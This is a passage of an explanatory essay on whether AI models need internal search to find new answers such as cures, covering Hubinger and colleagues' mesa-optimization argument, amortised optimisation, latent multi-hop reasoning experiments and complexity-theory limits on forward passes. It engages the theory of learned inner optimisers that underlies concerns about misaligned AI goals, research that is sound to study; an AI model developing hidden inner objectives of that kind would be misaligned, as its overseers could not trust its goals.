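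The choice is all or nothing only because each bit of search takes the same number of bits to supply here. If each further bit takes more than the last, a mixture can do better. With *f*(*x*) = *x*²/10 and ten tasks, 50 bits of search give a total of 125 bits per task, compared with 100 for either extreme.

Reaching 100 bits would also take a great deal of search, about 10^30 random candidates. Picking the best of a million provides only about 20 bits. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing power caps *x*. If the cap were 20 bits, a model facing 20 tasks would reach 60 bits per task in the first example, only slightly better than the 50 it would get from rules alone. To go much further, the model would need information about which candidates are worth generating.

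Hubinger and colleagues' second reason to expect search is that a search procedure can be short. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than writing a program that finds a path through any maze. Training that favours simple models might therefore produce such a program even if the training used only one maze. But a short general procedure need not be a search. Dead-end filling also solves many mazes and is at least as easy to describe.

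They also name conditions that make a model less likely to learn search. Pressure to answer quickly favours rules worked out in advance during training. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that helps only once most of it is in place. They also expected that when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, as with many models in 2019, most of the optimization would happen during training and leave "a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

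### Objections to the toy model

The formula treats the amount of training needed to learn to search, *f*(*x*), as independent of the tasks. Hubinger and colleagues defended this in a footnote to the version they posted on a forum, arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment. A commenter called the claim "blatantly false" for anything less general than an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. A practical search has to include knowledge of its subject, or it will repeat work that training has already done. The knowledge needed to search for drugs is of little use in searching for chess moves.

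The commenter added that many hard problems become easy when they have a particular structure. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false statements can meet a list of conditions. With 100 statements there are 2^100 combinations, and no known method is fast on every such problem. But the problem is easy if every condition either has the form "if A and B are true, then C is true" or forbids certain statements from all being true together. A program can then start with every statement false and change one to true only when an if-then condition requires it. After at most 100 changes, without guessing or undoing any of them, it has either met all the conditions or shown that no combination can.

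Another of the commenter's examples is finding the longest route through a network of one-way roads, which is hard in general but easy if the roads never loop back. If the network has 20 stages with two towns in each, and roads lead from each town to both towns in the next stage, there are about a million routes. A program that records only the longest route to each town needs 39 comparisons. This is still search, because the program compares partial routes, but it is much smaller than a search through every full route.

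One of the paper's authors replied that the difficulty of learning to optimise obviously varies somewhat between tasks, but he suspected that it varies much less than the amount of optimisation they need. The commenter had "the opposite intuition quite strongly", and the exchange ended there. The published paper says only that the difficulty should be "relatively independent" of the environment. Neither the author nor the commenter offered a measurement, so the toy model gives a reason why varied tasks might favour search but no way to tell how varied they must be.

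The same commenter thought that search generalises well only if the system can identify its options, predict what each would lead to and judge how good that would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, can do this because its developers gave it the rules. The commenter contrasted it with the systems that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft, whose developers didn't use AlphaZero's approach and whose performance seemed to come mostly from training. A drug model lacks AlphaZero's advantage because nobody can give it the rules of the human body. If its predictions are poor, searching through more compounds may only find more whose benefits it overestimates.

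The commenter even claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Someone else replied with a game built on a cryptographic hash, where heuristics seem useless, and the commenter conceded that "realistic" had no definition yet. In 2019, Shah was also sceptical about parts of this argument but still thought learned search was likely. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a probability of about 70% that human-level general AI would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent is too inefficient to do sophisticated learning by itself, so it would have to produce a model that optimises.

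A commenter on the forum post described watching their child play logic puzzles. At the start of a new game she tried moves at random and went back when they failed. With practice she recognised solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle. When the puzzles changed so much that her intuitions stopped working, she returned to trial and error. People, at least, seem to search more when a problem is new to them.

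How new a problem is depends on what it shares with earlier ones, which makes it hard to say what counts as a separate task when setting *N*. The formula assumes that every task needs a distinct policy. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many different tasks with a single policy for predicting text. Similarly, one procedure solves a thousand different pairs of linear equations. If the pairs count as a thousand tasks, training in the example above can give each only one bit without search, but if they count as one task, all 1,000 bits apply to every pair. Hubinger and colleagues call their definition of *N* "somewhat vague", because the same environment can be divided into tasks in several ways.

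For medicine, *N* depends on how much diseases have in common. A limited set of regularities, such as which molecular shapes bind to which proteins, might cover many diseases, including some that nobody can treat yet. A model could then learn in training most of what it needs to produce a cure. If each untreated disease instead has to be worked out from its own details, rules learned from other diseases will help little, and a model that can search will have the advantage.

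## The argument that trained weights can already hold the answer

People who think a model can produce a new answer without searching build their case on the regularities that new problems share with old ones. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training is already a vast search, through possible settings of the weights.
2. What training finds are general regularities, which cover more cases than the examples they came from.
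3. The answer to a new problem can follow from these regularities in one forward pass, or in the few passes needed to write it out.

The argument only has to show that one direct route exists, while the opposing argument has to rule out every direct route. The argument clearly succeeds for easy problems, since a network that has learned to add can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Most of the doubt about applying it to cures concerns the third premise.

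### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes two ways of getting a good answer. A direct optimiser searches for the best-scoring answer each time it receives a problem. An amortised optimiser applies a function, learned from many earlier problems, that turns a problem into an answer. The word "amortised" refers to spreading the computation used in training over many later answers.

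Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the mathematics. Let *x* be a problem, *y* a possible answer, and *f*(*y*; *x*) a score that is lower for better answers. Direct optimisation finds

*y*(*x*) = argmin over *y* of *f*(*y*; *x*)

where "argmin" means the value that makes the score lowest. Amortised optimisation uses a model *M* with weights *θ*, and chooses the weights instead:

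*θ* = argmin over *θ* of the average of *f*(*M*(*x*; *θ*); *x*) over the training problems

The answer to a new problem is then *M*(*x*; *θ*).

Suppose a farmer has *x* metres of fence and wants the rectangular pen with the largest area. The width of the pen is *y*, and *f* is the negative of its area. For 40 metres of fence, a direct optimiser might try widths of 5, 8 and 12 metres, which give 75, 96 and 96 square metres, before settling on 10, which gives 100. An amortised model could have a single weight, which it multiplies by the length of the fence. Training on many lengths would bring that weight to 0.25. Given 52 metres, the model outputs 13, the best width. It does this without comparing widths, and 52 metres need not have been in the training data.

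In one example from Amos, a trained network solved 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds, about 20,000 times as long. The problems came from a model that compresses images of handwritten digits.

Amos calls a model "fully amortised" if it never uses *f* after training, and "semi-amortised" if it uses *f* as it runs, usually over several rounds. A fully amortised network can still search if it has learned an approximation of *f* and uses it to compare candidates in its activations. Millidge describes the mesa-optimizers of Hubinger and colleagues as direct optimisers that form inside an amortised one. He suspected that the fixed length of a forward pass makes a powerful direct optimiser hard to build. A commenter replied that nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires, and that networks with a fixed-length forward pass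 can compute a surprisingly large range of functions.

### Where amortisation stops working

Suppose the farmer now wants a second fence across the middle of the pen, parallel to the two sides that set its width. With 48 metres of fencing, the best width is 8, which gives 96 square metres. The trained model still multiplies by 0.25 and outputs 12, which gives only 72. A direct optimiser given the new area formula would find 8 without further training. Millidge argues more generally that an amortised model depends on how well its learned function extends to new cases, and doubts that current networks can extend theirs arbitrarily far. A direct optimiser with the right score is limited mainly by computing time.

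Amos warns that amortisation "does *not* magically solve otherwise intractable optimization problems". In most of its successes, standard methods could already solve each problem, and the difficulty was solving very many of them. Amortisation works best when the problems are closely related and a small change in the problem produces a small change in the answer. Many drug problems lack this second property, because changing a few atoms can make a useful compound useless. But Amos accepts that an amortised model can sometimes beat a direct method that gets stuck, because the model has information from other problems.

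Training also needs a signal, which comes either from known best answers that the model copies or from scoring the model's own answers with *f*. For a disease with no known treatment, there is no answer to copy, and scoring a candidate may take a clinical trial. A model would therefore have to learn the relevant regularities from something else, such as diseases that do have treatments, laboratory measurements or medical text.

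Millidge considers asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem nobody can solve today. A model trained to predict existing text learns what people would write, and people today would write speculation, so better prediction brings the model closer to that speculation than to the solution. This is a good reason to doubt that prediction alone makes a model output unknown answers, but it doesn't show that the weights lack the information to compute them. Developers now also train models on whether their answers are correct.

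### Heuristics on a fixed budget

In a 2019 comment, Rohin Shah claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. The claim is about what a set of heuristics could do if someone had it, and leaves open whether training would find it. It is therefore consistent with Shah's estimate, from the same year, that human-level AI would probably search internally. The claim is also almost trivially true if the heuristics can take up unlimited space, because a long enough list of them could cover every case.

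Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes a stronger case because it takes limits on computation into account. It answers the argument that training favours search because a search procedure is short. Vendrov agrees that the shortest program for a task is often a search. An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. The program is tiny, but ten cards have 3.6 million possible orders, so sorting them can take millions of shuffles. Human programmers value short programs because their own time is expensive, whereas gradient descent tunes a computation whose size engineers have already fixed. Vendrov's illustration allows at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better rule.

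Vendrov's figures give the network a budget of 5 billion operations. If working out the consequences of one plan took 50 million, the network could examine 100 plans and do nothing else. Picking the best of 100 random plans narrows the options less than halving them seven times would. Shah later made a similar point to John Wentworth, that a model with 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. He thought it might well consider ten, or even a million, but that most of the quality would then come from whatever proposed those plans.

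Vendrov makes an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where search may be the best use of a network's operations. The argument also covers only a single pass, and a model that reasons in writing can run thousands. A later commenter found Shah's remark ironic in light of OpenAI's o-series, models trained to reason at length before answering.

Wentworth replied that people who think search is inefficient are picturing a crude version. A good search uses heuristics, and some methods produce heuristics for almost any problem. One is to drop some of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide. Without its walls, the shortest route through a maze is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the goal suggests which way to explore first, for any start and any goal. Similarly, a busy person planning a shopping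 trip can first find a free hour, which rules out most possible trips, and the same heuristic helps in planning a meeting. Wentworth concluded that a general search procedure with a few such heuristics would be compact and efficient, and that training should favour it.

Shah asked why training would keep the procedure general if the system only ever pursued one goal, since heuristics tailored to that goal would work better. Wentworth answered that a search keeps generating new subgoals. For example, someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle first looks for one to San Francisco or Sacramento. Shah accepted that his efficiency objection did not clearly apply to such a design, but still expected models to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller role. Neither had measurements from a real network. Wentworth's reply makes internal search more plausible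 than Vendrov's budget suggests, but it doesn't show that a direct rule would fail.

The commenter whose child played logic puzzles was the computer engineer Wei Dai. He was replying to Shah's claim that people learn well without "search", at least in a strict sense of the word. Dai added that he often worked through such puzzles by trial and error in his head. Shah agreed that simulating moves is search when the player knows the rules, but thought people usually lack such a good model of their situation and need some other method.

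The child's progress is consistent with both sides, because her searching built up the intuitions that later replaced it. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on heuristics shaped by years of explicit calculation. The essay predicts a similar mixture of heuristics and search in neural networks. Finding a treatment for a disease that has none might be similar enough to familiar problems for learned heuristics to work, or it might be different enough to require a new search.

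### Where the searching was done

Someone who believes that cures require search could accept all of this and still say that amortisation only moves the search earlier. Gradient descent went through many weight settings, and the people who wrote the training text had done their own trial and error before that. Donald Campbell would have agreed, since he traced every mental shortcut back to earlier trial and error.

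In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is an extreme case of this. Its programmers list every conversation that could fit into an hour of typing and keep the sensible ones. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls this the best argument against judging a computer by its conversation alone.

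Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but because of how it uses language, not because of its inner workings. The dispute over search doesn't depend on who is right about intelligence, because the definition of search refers to the internal process.

In his 2008 essay on consciousness, *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where such a table could have come from. Almost all possible tables contain gibberish, so something must have selected the answers in a table that contains sensible ones. Yudkowsky advises tracing the improbable result back to whatever produced it, which for Block's machine is the programmers.

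The objection is therefore correct for a lookup table. If an entry names a working cure, either the builder had already identified that cure or the entry is correct by luck, so the table cannot reliably produce a solution that is new to its builder.

The fence model differs because nothing ever compared widths for a 52-metre fence, before or after training. Gradient descent searched for the value of a weight, and the right width for 52 metres followed from it. Similarly, if a model learned from treated diseases how to name a compound for an untreated one, its training would have involved a search, but not a search for that cure. Counting this kind of search weakens the original claim that a rare answer can be found only by generating and testing candidates for it. The claim becomes only that some search contributed to the system that found the answer.

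A real model also can't store a separate answer to every question it might receive, because a table of every possible 20-word input would need vastly more entries than any model has weights. A model that answers a wide range of new questions correctly must therefore compute many of the answers. Whether it compares candidates when it does so is a factual question about the network that its training history doesn't settle.

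### Unknown answers in published text

The third premise is easier to believe if previously unknown answers have turned out to follow from what people had already written. Don Swanson's fish oil proposal is the classic case. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he described two more links besides blood viscosity. Fish oil made platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict, and papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported problems with both. Fish oil researchers and Raynaud's researchers hardly cited each other. In 1989 DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks brought on by cold in patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, but it did not help those whose Raynaud's resulted from another illness.

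The answer was implicit in the literature, but so were many useless combinations. Ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million pairs. Swanson later worked with Neil Smalheiser on Arrowsmith, a program that helps researchers search for promising links by listing the terms that two sets of papers have in common. An answer can follow from known facts in two short steps and still be hard to find, because nobody knows which facts to combine.

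Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, used training to combine information from separate abstracts. They trained a small network on 3.3 million abstracts to predict which words appear near each other. Training gave each word a vector, a list of 200 numbers, and words used in similar contexts got similar vectors. They then ranked compounds by how close their vectors were to that of "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. Some compounds ranked high although no abstract mentioned them together with thermoelectrics, because they and "thermoelectric" appeared near some of the same words, such as those for related crystal types or electronic properties.

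The researchers tested the method on past discoveries by repeating the training on abstracts published before various cut-off years from 2001 onwards. Compounds in the top 50 were on average about eight times as likely as a random unstudied compound to be investigated as thermoelectrics within the next five years. A compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, one of the best thermoelectrics known in 2019, would have ranked among the top five compounds four years before anyone reported it in 2012.

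A compound counted as a hit once someone had studied it, whether or not it performed well, so part of this success may reflect what scientists were likely to try next. But the researchers also used quantum-mechanical simulations to calculate how well their current top ten compounds should convert heat into electrical power. The average result was 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics.

Both sides can cite this result. The network computed nothing like a plan or a simulation, and each compound's score came directly from two stored vectors. Training made the scores fairly accurate, and each took little compute, but a separate program still had to score thousands of compounds and keep the best, which is a wide, shallow search in an outer loop.

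### Joining separate facts without writing

A language model has no such program when it answers directly, so it must combine what it knows either during training or within its forward passes, and researchers have tested both possibilities.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact from training when no single example states it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". No single distance was enough to identify the city. Afterwards, the models could often say that it was Paris, and answer questions about its country, without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained only on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs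 could write down its formula. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated.

The mechanism may be simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many experiments of this type the extra training mostly adds one fixed vector to the model's activations, which pushes the model towards a general concept. Training only such a vector could produce the same effect. On this account, gradient descent does the inferring by adjusting the vector until it fits all the examples, and the model only outputs the result. This closely matches the first two premises. It also limits the finding, because the model already had the concept of Paris that the vector points to.

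Combining facts inside a forward pass has proved harder. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. One document might name a person's spouse, and another the city where that spouse was born. The models learned both facts and could work out where the person's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance unless both facts had appeared in the same training document.

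A 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, reported that models can combine an invented fact with a real one learned in their original training. It also warned that a model may seem to combine real facts when it has seen the answer somewhere or can guess it, and that it may fail to combine invented facts only because brief extra training stores them differently.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) suggests why it matters where a model stores a fact. Each layer has its own weights, so a model that identifies the spouse in its middle layers needs the spouse's birthplace to be stored in a later layer, because it cannot return to the early layers in the same pass. The small transformers in this study learned to combine facts only when training continued long after they had memorised the examples, and even then they failed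 on facts they had never had to combine with others.

The type of fact also matters. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed questions that models could answer through shortcuts, then measured how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing out intermediate steps. The best models succeeded 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

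Newer models are better at this. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested them on chains of real facts that were unlikely to appear together in any text. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately. In some runs Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question. These carry no information about the answer but give the network more positions to compute at.

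| Model | Two facts | Two facts, with added numbers | Three facts | Three facts, with added numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, answered about 10% of the two-fact questions correctly. No model did much better than chance with four facts. Adding the numbers makes the computation wider but hardly any deeper, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain why models failed without them.

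Longer chains may be harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The models could learn to follow them in one pass, but the number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. Starting with short chains reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it. If large models behave similarly, a model could find a cure two steps from known facts in a single pass, but probably not one twenty steps away, unless training had compressed several of the steps into one.

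The questions in these chain experiments also give more help than a medical problem would. The question about Tesla states which fact to retrieve first and what to do with it. Swanson started from a disease and was given no intermediate step. A model in his position would have to pick out viscous blood from all the features of Raynaud's syndrome, then fish oil from everything that affects viscosity. Strong learned associations might lead it straight there, as they led from "thermoelectric" to the copper compound. If several routes seemed equally promising, it would need some way to choose between them.

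## What complexity theory allows a model to do without search

How much of a problem training can solve in advance is partly a mathematical question. Complexity theorists study how the time, memory and other resources a problem needs grow with its size. They can answer the question exactly for a few artificial problems and have conjectures about many others. One useful artificial problem is the game built on a cryptographic hash, which a commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues raised as an objection to Rohin Shah's claim about heuristics.

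### A game with no patterns to learn

Two players start with an empty string and take ten turns between them. In each turn, the player adds the letter A or B to the end of the string, and a program replaces the string with its hash, a scrambled 256-bit number computed with the widely used SHA-256 function. After the tenth turn, the first player wins if the first bit is 1, and the second player wins if it is 0. Changing a single letter produces a hash that looks unrelated, so no position looks more promising than any other.

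A player who wants to be sure of the best move has to work backwards from the end. There are two possible strings after the first turn, four after the second and 1,024 after the tenth, so computing them all takes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 hashes. The player marks each final string as a win or a loss, then goes back one turn at a time. A position is a win for whoever moves next if at least one of the two letters leads to a win for them. If the bits behave like coin flips, the second player can force a win from about 98% of starting strings, because the second player makes the last choice.

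The game always starts from the same empty string, so someone can compute the 2,046 hashes once, in advance, and write down the winning moves. A complete strategy for the first player has only 31 moves: one for the opening turn, then one for each of the 2, 4, 8 and 16 sequences of letters that the opponent could have played by the later turns. A strategy for the second player has 62. A player with the right list never has to compute a hash, because the opponent's letters determine which entry to use. A small neural network could memorise the list, so for this game the search can happen once, during training.

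If the game starts from a random 256-bit string instead, such a list doesn't help, because there are about 10^77 possible starts and knowing the winning moves for one start doesn't help find them for another. As far as anyone knows, a player has to compute hashes during the game. Different branches can be computed in parallel, but the ten hashes along each branch have to be computed in order, and each hash takes at least 64 sequential rounds. Even a little search helps a lot against a weak opponent. If both players choose letters at random, except that the second player tries both letters on the last turn, the second player wins about 75% of games while computing only two hashes per game.

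The commenter also suggested a one-player version, in which the player starts from a random string and chooses all ten letters to try to make the first bit 1. Half of the possible sequences win, so a random guess succeeds half the time, and trying sequences until one works takes two tries on average. Shah later wrote that he was no longer sure whether a network could learn this version, and that he would not be surprised if one achieved some accuracy without memorising every answer.

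The one-player game becomes hard only when fewer sequences win. If the first *k* bits all have to be 1, a random sequence works with probability 1/2^*k*, so the player needs about 2^*k* tries. That is about a thousand tries for ten bits, a million for twenty and a trillion for forty. (Requiring more than ten bits also takes a longer game, since ten turns allow only 1,024 sequences.) The argument for search is about this situation, where good answers are rare and can be identified only by testing.

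Nobody has proved that SHA-256 has no exploitable pattern. Cryptographers trust it because more than two decades of attempts to find one have failed. Trust based on failed attempts can be misplaced. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was virtually certain that AI laboratories had made major discoveries about breaking cryptography. Ten days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but they did not name the algorithms.

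### What fits into one forward pass

To study what one forward pass can compute, theorists imagine a family of networks, one for each input length, all with the same number of layers. The layers may be wider for longer inputs, but their width can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Each unit computes an AND, OR or NOT of its inputs or takes a majority vote among them. The class of problems that such networks can solve is called TC0.

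*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) reviews several earlier proofs, including work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot solve problems outside TC0. This limit applies to a single forward pass, whatever the weights are.

The problems in TC0 include adding and multiplying long numbers, counting, and sorting. A network can sort a thousand names by comparing every pair at the same time, then counting how many names come before each one to get its position. Sorting ten thousand names this way would require wider layers, but not more layers.

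A network can pick the best of many candidates in much the same way, provided that scoring each one is also a shallow computation. The theorems therefore allow a wide, shallow search inside a forward pass, but they rule out computations whose number of dependent steps must grow with the input.

The ball under five cups seems to need such a computation. Theorists widely believe that no network of fixed depth can track the ball through instruction lists of arbitrary length, but nobody had proved it when Liu and colleagues wrote. In practice, though, combining neighbouring instructions reduces a million of them to one in twenty rounds, so a model with a few dozen layers may have enough depth for any list that fits into its input. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

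### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on depth. The standard way to measure the gain is to compare a transformer with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time and can run any program given enough time and memory. Nwadike and colleagues cite Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that writes *t* tokens can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine.

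Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that if the number of tokens can grow as a fixed power of the input length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Sorting and finding the shortest route through a maze are both in P.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves the corresponding result for logic circuits. It also reports experiments on tasks such as combining permutations, the problem behind the five cups. Writing out intermediate results greatly improved accuracy, especially for transformers with few layers. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, so experiments like these are needed to show that gradient descent can find them.

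Running a network many times does not always add depth. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise a little at a time, may run for hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network that removes the noise is limited to TC0, the whole process is too, even with infinitely many steps. Their proof assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output stays fixed as the problem grows. Roughly speaking, the steps converge on an answer so quickly that a fixed number of them would be enough. Written reasoning is different because a token can record an intermediate result that later passes build on.

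### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that for many important problems, more parallel computation is not enough, and progress requires more steps in sequence. They call this the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. Their illustration is sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many squares independently, so extra helpers speed things up. In a hard one, each square depends on others, and extra helpers mostly wait. (A long chain of forced deductions of this kind need not involve any search.)

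Their formal definition allows more depth than TC0. The number of layers can grow with the input, but only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that might mean about 20 layers (the base-2 logarithm) or 400 (its square). They call a problem "inherently serial" if no network of manageable width can solve it within such a depth.

One example is Rule 110, which generates rows of black and white cells from a starting row. Each new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is white if all three are black, all three are white, or only the left one is black. Otherwise it is black. One can find the colour of a cell in row 1,000 by computing the rows in order, and nobody knows a much faster method that always works.

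A similar rule has a shortcut. Suppose a cell turns black when exactly one of the two neighbours above, left and right, is black. After 1,024 rows, a cell is black when exactly one of two cells in the starting row is black, those 1,024 places to its left and right. A network that had learned this formula could find the cell's colour with one comparison, without simulating the rows in between or considering alternatives. Other problems that look sequential may also have shortcuts that a person or a training process could find.

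The evidence that Rule 110 has no comparable shortcut is indirect. Mathematicians have proved that it can simulate any computer and that predicting it is P-complete, which means that any problem in P can be efficiently translated into a question about Rule 110. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 would therefore give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so Liu and colleagues had to assume it.

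Their other examples have the same foundation:

- Predicting many moving bodies. Billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can also imitate any computer, so an exact prediction may require following every collision.
- Making a series of decisions. Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which, given the assumption, even choosing approximately the best actions is inherently serial.
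- Answering mathematical questions. Each step of a school word problem may use the result of an earlier one, which resembles a known P-complete problem. This is an argument from resemblance, and they describe such questions as "likely" serial.

Experiments give the hypothesis some support. In one that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers trained networks to control a simulated human body. A network with eight layers did better than one with four layers that was sixteen times as wide. In another, language models answered mathematics questions from four benchmarks with a fixed token budget. One long chain of reasoning worked better than a majority vote over several short ones. These results suggest that depth helps on such tasks, though some of the benefit may come from how easily the different designs train.

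### Trading storage for time

A trained model can also store partial results, which shorten the remaining work without eliminating it. The cryptographer Martin Hellman published a method for doing this in 1980. Its simplest version uses a permutation *f*, a rule that sends each of *N* items to one of the same *N* items, with no two sent to the same one. Applying *f* is easy, and the task is to find the item that *f* sends to a given item *y*.

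Applying *f* repeatedly leads round a loop and back to the start. Suppose the loop has 12 items and the only way to find their order is to apply *f*. Before it receives *y*, a program goes round the loop once and stores every fourth item, along with the stored item before it. When *y* arrives, the program applies *f* repeatedly until it reaches a stored item, then jumps back to the previous stored item. It applies *f* from there until it finds the item that *f* maps to *y*, which is the answer. This takes about four steps, compared with about 12 for going round the whole loop.

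In general, a table with *S* entries leaves about *T* steps for each new question, where *S* × *T* = *N*. For 2^40 items, or about 1.1 trillion, the trade looks like this:

| Entries stored in advance | Steps left for each question |
|---|---|
| None | Up to 1.1 trillion |
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 2^30 (about a billion) |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 2^20 (about a million) |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 2^10 (about a thousand) |
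| 2^40 (all of them) | One look-up |

Building the table requires going through all 1.1 trillion items, a one-time computation comparable to training. In 1990 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that no method can do substantially better if all it can do with *f* is apply it. This is one of the few results in the area that need no unproved assumption, because it covers only methods that cannot use the internal structure of *f*. If *f* turns out to follow a simple rule, such as "add 7 and start again after 12", anyone can reverse it by subtracting 7, without a table.

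If each of the 27 billion weights in the largest Gemma 3 model could hold one table entry, only about 40 steps would remain at run time for 2^40 items. But for 2^100 items, about 5 × 10^19 steps would remain, and the table would hardly help. If the problem has no regularities to exploit, stored knowledge can replace work at run time only while the table covers a sizeable share of the possible questions.

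Game programs show a looser version of the same tradeoff. Liu and colleagues cite data on the board game Hex in which programs at every level of training played better when they examined more positions before each move.

### Advice for problems that are easy to check

For many problems, people can check a proposed solution quickly but know no quick way to find one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a group means looking up 44,850 pairs. Trying every group of 300 would take far too long, and Fortnow notes that nobody knows a significantly faster method.

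Problems whose solutions are easy to check in this way make up the class NP. The P versus NP problem is whether all of them can also be solved quickly, and it was still open in December 2026. Most theorists expect the answer to be no. Fortnow does not think a person or machine will prove it in his lifetime, while Aaronson felt in late November that a proof was "not far".

Until October 2026, many theorists went further and assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that every method for solving satisfiability problems with at most three statements per condition has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of statements, *n*. This was true of the methods known then, though they were much faster than trying all 2^*n* combinations. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes the hypothesis more loosely, as the idea that computers can solve some problems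 only by trying nearly every possible answer.

AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis. Hundreds of studies had relied on this careful version of the belief that a problem requires near-exhaustive search, so even a belief that seems obvious may not be a safe assumption. The proof does not supply a fast method for practical use. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements would need much more research. The refutation also had little effect on expectations about P versus NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% when AI models proved an algebraic version of the claim.

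Trained weights resemble what theorists call "advice", which is information prepared beforehand, with no limit on computation, for all inputs of a given length. A fast program can then consult it when an input arrives. If advice of manageable length were enough to solve every NP problem quickly, a model's weights might in principle hold that advice.

In the one-player hash game, the question is whether there is a winning sequence of letters. In the two-player game, it is whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end. Theorists sort such questions into levels by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" phrases they need, and call these levels the polynomial hierarchy. Each level seems to contain harder problems than the one below. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if manageable advice were enough for NP, all the levels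 above the second would collapse into it, so a question with ten alternating phrases could always be rephrased as one with two.

Most theorists find such a collapse very hard to believe, so the theorem is good evidence, though not proof, that no manageable set of weights gives quick solutions to all NP problems. A proof that no such set exists would also prove that P and NP differ. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that to prove this, one would have to show that every possible set of weights fails on a problem like the Facebook one.

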